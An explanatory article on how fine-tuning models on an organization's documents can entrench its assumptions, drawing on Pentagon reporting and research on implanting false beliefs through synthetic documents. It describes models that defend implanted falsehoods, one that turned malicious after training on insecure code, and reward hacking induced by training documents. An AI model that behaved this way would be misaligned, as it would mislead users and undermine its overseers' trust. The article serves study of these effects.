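# Fine-tuning on an organization's own documents and the entrenchment of institutional assumptions

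## How organizations adapt language models, and what an institutional assumption is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude learned to do this from an enormous body of mostly public text. They can answer questions on nearly any subject, but they contain little about how a particular hospital, army or insurance company works internally. Many organizations want a model that uses their vocabulary and follows their procedures, and they can adapt one using their manuals, years of reports and the judgment of staff they trust.

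The same material also contains the organization's mistakes. A manual can be wrong or out of date in ways that nobody inside notices any more, and training on it may pass the mistake to the model. The model would then repeat the error to staff while sounding well informed. But a model that has learned the procedures in detail might also be better at exposing where they fail. Which of these happens depends first on how the organization adapts the model.

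### The general model

A *general model* is a language model as its developer supplies it, before an organization trains it further. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of its making, pretraining, the developer runs text through the program in small chunks (tokens, each a word or part of one) and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers

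$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, lists the usual ingredients: a large part of the web, then code, digitized books, academic papers and encyclopedias. In Dolma, one of the few such collections that its makers have released in full, web pages make up 85.3% of three trillion tokens. The collecting also stops at some date. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it stopped in September 2024.

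Developers seldom sell a language model that has only been pretrained. They train it further on example answers and human ratings, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. An organization that buys access gets the result of all these stages.

### Training that changes the weights

*Continued pretraining* repeats the first stage on the organization's own raw text, with the same formula. The formula treats every sentence as a string to predict, whether it is true or false, and whether it states a current rule or one the organization dropped years ago. A belief that appears in five hundred documents can push the weights in the same direction five hundred times. A belief that no document states can still shape the text if every plan depends on it. This follows from the formula, but experiments are needed to show how much it changes what a model asserts.

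*Supervised fine-tuning* uses example questions paired with the answers the model should give. The formula is again the same, except that normally only the answer's tokens count. Somebody has to choose the questions, so the examples will leave out any question that nobody in the organization thinks to ask.

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers, one marked better. A common version gives every answer a score $r$ and treats the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

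$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Engineers fit the scores to the ratings, then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing the starting model too much. This procedure favors true answers only to the extent that the raters do. If the raters prefer answers that agree with the organization's policy, those answers get higher scores.

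*Low-rank adapters* let an engineer do any of this training with fewer computing resources. Models keep their weights in large tables, or matrices. A matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The engineer freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ (4,096 by 16) and $A$ (16 by 4,096), so that the model computes with $W + BA$. Together, $B$ and $A$ have 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many as $W$, but the change they make can act along only 16 directions at once. Because the original weights stay intact, the engineer can detach the adapter to restore the general model.

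A general model that has gone through any of this training on an organization's documents, feedback or decisions is a *tuned model*. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that supervised fine-tuning and preference training alter the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so they don't add a removable layer over an unchanged core, though people sometimes picture them that way. An adapter is a partial exception because it is a separate file. But while it is attached, its numbers add to the weights wherever the engineer has placed it, and nobody can simply remove the organization's opinions from it and keep the vocabulary.

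### Prompting and retrieval

Two other methods don't change the weights. In *prompting*, the organization writes instructions that the model receives along with each question. In *retrieval*, software searches a store of documents for each question and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Lin calls what is stored in the weights *parametric memory* and what is in the input *contextual memory*, which lasts only as long as the text stays in the input.

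Retrieval can also narrow an answer, since a model given only the hospital's manual may well follow it. But a sceptical reader can check which passages the software supplied, add an outside source and ask again. The reader cannot get a comparable list from a model's weights, and the influence of training persists after the documents are removed.

An organization's choice of methods depends partly on its supplier. Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download and modify (open models), while others keep them private (closed models). A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima described most leading models as closed, which limits how far customers can customize them.

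### What the documents leave out

Organizations draw on a few common kinds of material. The last column below contains arguments based on why people write such documents, not measurements.

| Material | Usual route into the model | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and policy | Continued pretraining, retrieval | The options its writers rejected, and their reasons |
| Manuals | Continued pretraining, question-and-answer pairs, retrieval | Why a step exists, and the workarounds staff really use |
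| Past reports | Continued pretraining, model answers | Near misses nobody wrote up, and doubts that editors cut |
| Staff edits and ratings | Preference training | The views of patients, customers, rivals and former staff |
| Records of decisions | Supervised fine-tuning, with the case as question and the decision as answer | What would have happened under the other choice |

The gap in decision records is the hardest to repair. A bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so its files cannot show that the refusal was a mistake. Some defense models have already been trained on doctrine, the written principles by which an army fights. In that case, the rejected options may at least be preserved in an archive.

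### Assumptions, blind spots and entrenchment

An *institutional assumption* is a belief built into an organization's documents and procedures, usually without an argument for it. Suppose a hospital's busiest season has always been winter. Its staffing plans, leave rules and annual reports all rely on that fact, but none includes an argument for it, because for forty years there was no reason to include one. Most institutional assumptions are sound, and staff could not get their work done if they had to defend each one.

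If summer heatwaves now fill more beds than influenza does, the assumption has become a *blind spot*. A blind spot is an institutional assumption that is false or outdated, or a possibility that the documents leave out, such as a power failure during a heatwave if no plan mentions one.

A manager now asks a model to review a plan that cuts staff in July. The general model was trained on plenty of text about heatwaves, and its review includes a warning that hot summers can fill hospitals and that the plan may need to allow for this. The tuned model corrects the formatting, cites the right leave policy and approves the plan. This difference is an example of *entrenchment*, which means that a tuned model questions an institutional assumption less often than the general model it came from, or makes the assumption harder for staff to question. The second part of the definition applies when the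 manager presents the tuned model's approval to the board as an independent opinion.

An entrenched assumption differs from an ordinary factual error and from a leak. If the model says a ward has 24 beds when it has 28, anyone can check the number, and training on the hospital's records will probably correct the error. Training on the same records could strengthen the assumption about winter. A leak occurs when the model reveals something true to the wrong person, such as telling a porter a patient's diagnosis. Entrenchment can occur even when every reader has permission to see everything.

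### Who is doing this now

The US military is the most prominent current case, though public accounts often confuse training a model on documents with giving it documents to read. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data center would hold a copy of the model and the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with clearance. Models already used on classified networks could read such material to answer questions but could not learn from it. Under the plan, models would be trained on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which would change their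 weights. Officials planned to test the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

The risk that came up at the time was leakage. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that one model shared across the department could give personnel information above their clearance. Training a separate model for each clearance level would address leakage but not entrenchment, because each model would still absorb the assumptions in the reports at its level.

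The plan's current status is unclear. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies, but these cover deploying AI on classified networks, which does not require training. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers from deals signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The papers express a hope for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" and let the companies receive military benchmark datasets, which are sets of test questions that could be used to measure a model or to train one. The government blacked out its descriptions of the later deliverables, so the papers do not show whether classified training began. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) does not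 settle this either, because it refers to "military-tuned" models without explaining the tuning. None of these accounts reports that training has started or that the Pentagon has dropped the plan.

More is known about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). On August 31 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government edition of Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the official description of ChatGPT Mil, which lists its core features as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Custom GPTs are saved instructions and reference files that steer the model. All of these features work through prompts and retrieval. The Grok edition offers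 "reusable playbooks that capture and scale institutional knowledge", according to a release reproduced in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Nothing in that description implies a change to the weights either.

OpenAI might still have changed some weights while preparing the military edition. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) dates that work to February. The same month, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised that data on the platform would stay isolated and would not train its public or commercial models. The promise does not cover a model built only for military use, though none of these accounts describes one. On the public evidence, GenAI.mil uses general models supplied with military documents. Using the platform can still affect how hard an assumption is to question. One official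 told Vincent in September that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

A contract document that surfaced in the same lawsuit called instead for a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both describe the document as a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause. A low refusal rate is weak evidence about entrenchment, because a model can comply with a request and still question its assumptions. For example, it can write the July staffing plan as asked and add that a heatwave would make the plan unworkable.

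Training on in-house material is easier to arrange with open models than with the large closed ones. Palantir, a data-analysis company, offers US agencies the Nemotron family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's page *Open Models, Closed Environments* advertises that companies and governments can fine-tune such models for their own uses. This is a vendor's description of what customers may do, and it does not show that any of them has done it. The Pentagon's May agreements also covered Nemotron and the startup Reflection AI, and TechSpot interpreted them as a push toward models that defense users can inspect and modify. In April, Fortune (2026) described companies that offer an alternative to training by helping agencies use off-the-shelf models on confidential data without exposing secrets through the training process. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of them, Ask Sage,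 estimated that market at about $2 billion.

### The question in testable form

To test whether a tuned model questions the organization's assumptions less often than the general model it came from, a tester gives both models the same tasks, each resting on a known assumption, and measures the share of answers that raise a doubt about it. If $q_G$ is the general model's share and $q_T$ is the tuned model's, entrenchment in the first sense means $q_T < q_G$. Testing for the second sense, in which staff themselves find an assumption harder to question, requires a study with human participants.

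The tester has to give both models the same instructions and retrieved documents. Otherwise a difference between their answers might come from those inputs rather than the training. Lin recommends testing fine-tuning in general this way, by applying or removing it while holding external filters fixed and seeing which behaviors change. An adapter makes this easy, because the engineer can switch it off. The tester also needs more than one answer per task, since a model usually draws each answer at random from many possible ones and may mention the heatwave on one run and omit it on the next. Blind spots and sound assumptions need separate counts. A tuned model that has stopped questioning sound rules has improved, and a single average could let that gain hide a loss of useful doubt.

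The general model is the baseline for this comparison, but it has biases of its own. Barolo observes that patterns common in the training text become common in the output while rare ones stay rare, and later training on human ratings pushes answers toward what those particular raters liked. Most web text may share the invented hospital's assumption that winter is the busy season. Neither model would then flag a problem with the July plan, $q_T$ would equal $q_G$, and the test would find no entrenchment even though both models had the blind spot.

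## Whether a model comes to believe the claims in its training documents

Suppose the invented hospital has 100 departmental reports that name its busiest season. Ninety of them give winter. The other ten, written after recent heatwaves, question this and give summer. An engineer runs continued pretraining on all 100. For the one word that names the season, the average next-word loss is

$$\ell(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p),$$

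where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "winter" and, for the moment, all the rest goes to "summer". The loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, where it is about 0.33. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.47, because the model now gives the ten dissenting reports almost no chance. If summer really is the busiest season, a well-informed model might give "winter" only 10%. Its loss would be 2.08, more than six times the minimum.

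The same holds for any word. If $q(x)$ is the share of the documents in which word $x$ comes next, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first part, $H(q)$, depends only on the archive. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the archive's shares, and is zero only when they match. Training can lower only the second part, so it rewards agreement with the documents whether or not they are true.

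If the software always picks the most likely word, a model that gives "winter" a 90% probability writes "winter" on every run, and the ten reports that list summer do not affect its output. Many systems instead draw words at random, after raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, where $T$ is a setting called temperature. One answer in ten is "summer" at $T = 1$, compared with about one in 82 at $T = 0.5$.

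Any probability the model gives to an answer that no report mentions, such as spring, has to come from the other two answers. Moving 5% to spring raises the minimum loss from 0.33 to 0.38. The general model may have started with some probability on spring, but each training step on these sentences lowers it.

Real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and it starts from a general model already trained on text about heatwaves. The model's predictions also depend on the surrounding text. If all ten dissenting reports came from the emergency department, the model could learn to write "summer" in that department's reports and "winter" everywhere else. A manager whose question looked like a finance document would then get the answer "winter", even though the weights also encoded the emergency department's dissent.

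Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this kind of training favors correct answers when right and wrong answers are equally common. Krestnikov trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

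When the errors were random, the largest of the four main networks, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solutions a 59% share. The three smaller networks showed no preference for them. When one false rule produced the errors for every problem of a type, the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. With one false rule of a different design, however, the correct share was about 56% at the largest size.

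An archive's scattered errors may therefore partly cancel out, but an error that everyone makes in the same way, such as a false institutional assumption, probably won't. However, a general model has a great deal of outside knowledge that could counter a false rule, which these networks lacked.

### Implanting a false claim on purpose

Researchers use *synthetic document fine-tuning* to test whether a large model will accept a claim that conflicts with what it has already learned. They have one language model write thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model on them. Wang and colleagues described the method on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025. They wanted a safety tool that could, for example, set a trap for a misbehaving model or replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and they implanted all but the least plausible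 claims. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has since used synthetic documents to train its model Claude to behave better.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post that replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, cautions that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that anyone can check. A model may assert a claim in one setting and reject it in another. In these experiments, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it behaves as if the claim were true.

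The most detailed study is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they first wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. Each document was about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained a low-rank adapter on the whole set.

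They sorted the claims by how hard they expected each to be to implant:

| Grade | Claims | Example of a false claim | Under critique and debate | Could a strict probe tell the claims from true ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 | Mostly held | For two of the five |
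| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly held | No |

A caveat to the last grade is that the general model's agreement was high before any training, because it already treated many of these invented events as plausible.

### Using the claim and defending it

The first group of tests checked whether a model would use a claim without being asked about it. One implanted claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model for smart-oven software, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers too ambiguous to classify. The trained models used the implanted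 claims in much of this work, except for the egregious claims.

One exchange resembles ordinary office use. The researchers had trained a model to believe that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match Fibonacci ratios. A user who never mentioned this asked whether a finance degree should require more psychology and neuroscience. The model recommended both subjects and cited invented brain-scan research in support. In the hospital, the belief about winter could surface in the same way when someone asks about leave rules or buying new cooling equipment, and nobody would think to check it.

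It is less clear how much training on a single claim changes a model's other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a small independent test, found that related beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model changed in the expected direction, but unrelated ones changed too. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones did not always change much.

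In the second group of tests, Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims. In one test, they told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. In another, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly stuck to the claim and often tried to persuade their opponent, using details from the synthetic documents. Models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned it.

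The critique test bears most directly on entrenchment. The researchers showed each model a passage based on the implanted claim and asked it to identify what was false. The trained models usually failed, except on the least plausible claims. In the Kansas example, the trained model had just written that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%, although voters had rejected it. The user then attributed that text to a different model with some false beliefs and asked what was wrong with it. The trained model raised a muddled point about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. This task was easier than reviewing the July staffing plan would be, because the user had said that the text contained an error, and a manager who wants a plan checked usually can't give that hint.

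Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce belief either, with any of the four methods the researchers used to extend it. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model sometimes recalled that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. It changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. High stakes didn't reliably make models give the true answer either. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, trained models kept to the subtle claims and the false past events far more than a model that was only pretending to believe them.

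Newer work on a smaller model partly confirms this. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim. A user then asked each model if it was sure, and next told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained copies kept to their claims more often than models that had the claim only in the prompt, but they also became worse at judging whether things were real or fictional. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not differ from the original model's by more than noise, so an organization that checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

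### Evidence from inside the model

Models can learn to repeat a claim without treating it as true, so Slocum and colleagues also examined the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to separate true statements from false ones. When they applied the probe to the trained models, it mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, again except for the egregious claims.

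This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe made the same mistake with models that had only received the claim in a prompt, and those models often dropped it when challenged. The researchers built a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed all the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before. Detecting a false claim doesn't show that the model doubts it, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does.

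Sutradhar and Roger translated a model's intermediate calculations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In a model trained on one false claim, these words still appeared for other false claims but not for the one it had learned. A tuned model's general ability to detect errors may therefore be a poor guide to whether it detects its own organization's errors.

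### Which claims take hold

Slocum and colleagues varied their documents to find out what made the method work. They began with documents that contained contradictions, vague wording and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less.

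The apparent authority of the source also made little difference to belief when the researchers rewrote the documents to credit the claim to well-known institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

These results are a concern for an organization with a uniform archive. Consistency helped strengthen belief, and templates, editors and approval chains exist partly to remove contradictions. If authority counts for little, a single careful study that overturns the winter assumption may carry no more weight in training than one routine staffing report, and there may be hundreds of those. The experiment did not test this directly, because every document in a set supported the same claim and had the same kind of source. Slocum and colleagues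 cite earlier work suggesting that models may favor trustworthy-looking sources when documents conflict, so a respected dissenting report might get some extra weight, but this is uncertain.

Training on many rewordings of a single description was enough to make a model state the claim when asked directly, but the model used the claim in related tasks only after training on many different kinds of documents. Many kinds of hospital paperwork rely on the winter assumption, so they provide that variety.

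Claims took hold much better when they were plausible to begin with. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the probability the general model gave each false claim relative to the truth. On most tests, this measure explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. Institutional assumptions are likely to score high on it, because most were true once or still sound sensible, and general web text may repeat them. Claims about an organization's internal affairs may take hold even more easily, because the general model's training data contains little or nothing that contradicts them.

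Mixing general text into the training data, known as *replay*, made the models less likely to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, but it did not strongly reduce their belief in the claim. Even a very small adapter, which could change each matrix along only a single direction, implanted claims effectively after ten passes through the documents.

Larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights. The method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when the researchers used example conversations instead of documents, so question-and-answer training can implant a claim too. All of these models are now well behind the best available. Sutradhar and Roger, whose models had at most 27 billion weights, think false claims could become harder to implant as models get more capable, because stronger models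 have firmer prior knowledge and may detect that a claim contradicts it.

### Documents that call the claim false

An organization's archive may also hold records of its mistakes, such as accident investigations, withdrawn manuals and audits of failed projects. One might expect these to teach a model what not to believe.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was fake and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A notice describing the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan" did no better. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognized that the documents were false, but training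 on the same documents still implanted the claims.

The next-word loss may explain this, because the notice takes up only a few dozen tokens, and training on the hundreds that follow still rewards the model for predicting text in which the claim is true. The researchers did prevent the learning with one change. They trained the models on example conversations that included an instruction to pretend the false claim was true, and when they removed the instruction after training, the models no longer stated the claim. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

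The wording of a denial may also matter. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes some small fine-tuning experiments in which plainly stating that the document was false had little effect. Naming a known fiction author as the source, or having a credible expert call the claim false, reduced belief significantly. This is one person's informal work, and it seems to conflict with the finding that a source's authority hardly matters. The two results may be compatible, since that finding concerns who makes a claim rather than who rejects it.

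These experiments apply most directly to a withdrawn manual with "superseded" stamped on its cover and 80 unchanged pages behind it. A proper accident report also describes the old belief, but it explains why that belief was wrong and gives the correct one, so part of the training reinforces the correction. None of these experiments used documents like that, and they could well teach the model the correct belief.

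In a preliminary study of model behavior, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, meaning to get a good score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. The documents contained no demonstrations of reward hacking, but training on them could still make it more or less common. Training on reports about nurses skipping a safety check might therefore make a model more or less likely to advise skipping it.

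*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) also includes an example based on real documents. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open general model, gives a confident answer that does not properly account for later corrections to the scientific record. One example can't show how common the problem is, but it is what we would expect from the 90-to-10 arithmetic if papers repeating a finding greatly outnumber the notices that withdraw it.

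### From synthetic documents to a real archive

All the experiments that implanted a claim used artificial text, and an office archive differs from that text in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

The obvious difference is the number of documents. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, models typically came to believe a claim after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The hospital has only 100 reports, but a large army or insurer could have thousands that rely on the same assumption. A smaller archive can also have a strong effect if the engineer trains on it repeatedly. When the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed, they could use far fewer different documents without weakening belief in the plausible claims. But for one egregious claim about software comments, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000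 documents about 20 times each instead of 40,000 documents once.

Real archives also contain more contradictions than the documents Sutradhar and Roger used, which a language model had edited to remove hedging and any hint of the truth. This matters because contradictions weakened the model's belief in the earlier study. But nobody in these studies trained a large general model on a 90-to-10 mixture and measured how often it reported the minority view. That experiment would be fairly cheap, since Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating a full set of documents at about $80 per claim with one of the models they used.

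Institutional assumptions usually go unstated, whereas the synthetic documents mostly assert their claim directly, which was one of the things that made training effective. Sutradhar and Roger also generated some documents that only assumed the claim or mentioned it in passing, but they did not test those separately. A model may believe an assumption less strongly if it shows only in how people draw up their plans. If the model does come to believe it, the assumption may also be harder to find, because no document in the archive states it.

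The claims were also mostly isolated facts, which Slocum and colleagues list as a limitation. They note that larger systems of connected beliefs, and beliefs about what people ought to do, remain untested. Military doctrine and hospital policy include many beliefs of both kinds.

The laboratory models were trained on a single subject, which probably makes their implanted beliefs easier to detect than a real tuned model's would be. Without countermeasures, they tended to bring the subject up where it didn't belong. One model, trained on false trial results for the drug Relyvrio, cited them when a user asked how US regulators generally evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often exposed the implanted claim, probably because the synthetic documents kept describing it as surprising. A hospital's reports would never describe a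 busy winter that way, so the same question would be unlikely to expose the winter assumption.

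## How an outlook in the documents spreads to other questions

An archive also reflects its writers' attitudes, which a list of its false claims would not capture. The writers of the invented hospital's reports might treat the departments' own figures as reliable and patients' complaints as a nuisance without stating either view. The attitude shows in what they check, whom they quote and which explanations they try first. A model fine-tuned on the reports could pick up this attitude and apply it to questions the reports don't cover, such as whether to invite outside inspectors.

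### Learning what kind of author writes this way

A model is pretrained on text by all kinds of writers, and it predicts the next word better if it can infer which kind wrote the passage. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers. They treat the assistant that users talk to as one of many characters a model can simulate. For a training example with question x and answer y, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, including in ways unrelated to the question.

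A simplified calculation shows why a faint slant could be enough. Suppose the model's predictions mix two kinds of author, a planner who trusts house procedure ($A$) and an outside reviewer ($B$). If training followed the rules of probability exactly, the odds between them after reports $d_1, \dots, d_n$ would be

$$\frac{P(A \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(B \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(d_i \mid A)}{p(d_i \mid B)}.$$

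If the planner starts at odds of 1 to 99, and each report is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the planner as from the reviewer, then 20 reports multiply those odds by about 3,325 and raise the planner's share of the mix from 1% to 97%. Each report is only weak evidence of who wrote it. The model's answer about inspectors can change even if none of the reports mention inspectors.

Real training doesn't compute these odds, and a model can also lower its loss by learning each topic separately. But a fact about the car park improves predictions on only a few reports, while a shift toward the planner's way of thinking improves them on every report, so nearly every training step pushes the model in that direction.

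The best-known evidence for this idea comes from Betley and colleagues, who in early 2025 trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips flaws into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the model more likely to adopt a malicious character. The effect went away when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, since the model was then only following instructions. Researchers have also found that certain patterns of internal activity appear when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people, and that artificially activating these patterns produces the same traits in the assistant.

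Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Other researchers attribute the same results to ordinary learning from data, or to the geometry of a model's internal calculations. For an organization, which explanation is right matters less than whether an outlook also spreads when the documents are real. The best evidence on that question comes from governments.

### State media in the training data

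In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of Chinese news that the state had scripted or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models.

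They found long stretches of shared wording in 3.1 million of them, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of them. Organizations have the same problem on a smaller scale. Staff paste policy paragraphs into emails, slides and project reports, so removing an outdated policy document from the training data leaves the copies behind.

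Commercial models were apparently trained on Chinese state media too. When given the first half of a phrase typical of state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced the rest nearly word for word between 3% and almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

To find out what such text does to a model, the researchers ran continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, an older open model that had seen very little Chinese. Separate copies got one of three sets of Chinese documents:

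- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media, with similar topics, years and lengths, but no script;
- web pages drawn at random from CulturaX, after removing anything that matched state media.

Each copy trained on up to 64,000 documents through a low-rank adapter. All then had the same supervised fine-tuning in English so that they could answer questions. For each of 144 political prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of a model that had received only the English fine-tuning, and chose the one more favorable to China's government. A score of 50% would mean no change.

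After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. The comparison texts also raised this rate, but by less, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted and unscripted news covered similar topics in the same years, so the gap between their effects suggests that the way the articles were written also made a difference.

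One question was whether China is an autocracy. The model without the Chinese training answered yes, as did the copy trained on random web pages. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

This experiment used an institution's real documents, and 6,400 is a realistic number for a large agency or insurer. Slocum and colleagues typically needed about as many to implant a single false claim. However, all the scored prompts were about China, so the result shows an outlook spreading from news stories to political judgments but doesn't show whether it spreads to unrelated subjects. The score also measures how often an answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was.

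Waight and colleagues note another limitation: their model saw the state media late in its training, and more recent text tends to have more influence. The experiment therefore doesn't closely match how a company builds a general model. But it is quite similar to what an organization does when it trains a finished general model on an archive, so the limitation is almost an advantage for this purpose.

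### House language as a trigger

The effect was strongest when the prompts were in Chinese. It carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the training text, and then to Korean. It also affected English.

The researchers used this pattern to examine commercial models that they couldn't retrain. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine human judges could not tell which language each prompt had been in. On questions about China, the judges picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give. A wider test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favorable to the government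 in the local language than in English. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the training experiment, because people who write in a country's language may be fonder of that country for reasons unrelated to state control.

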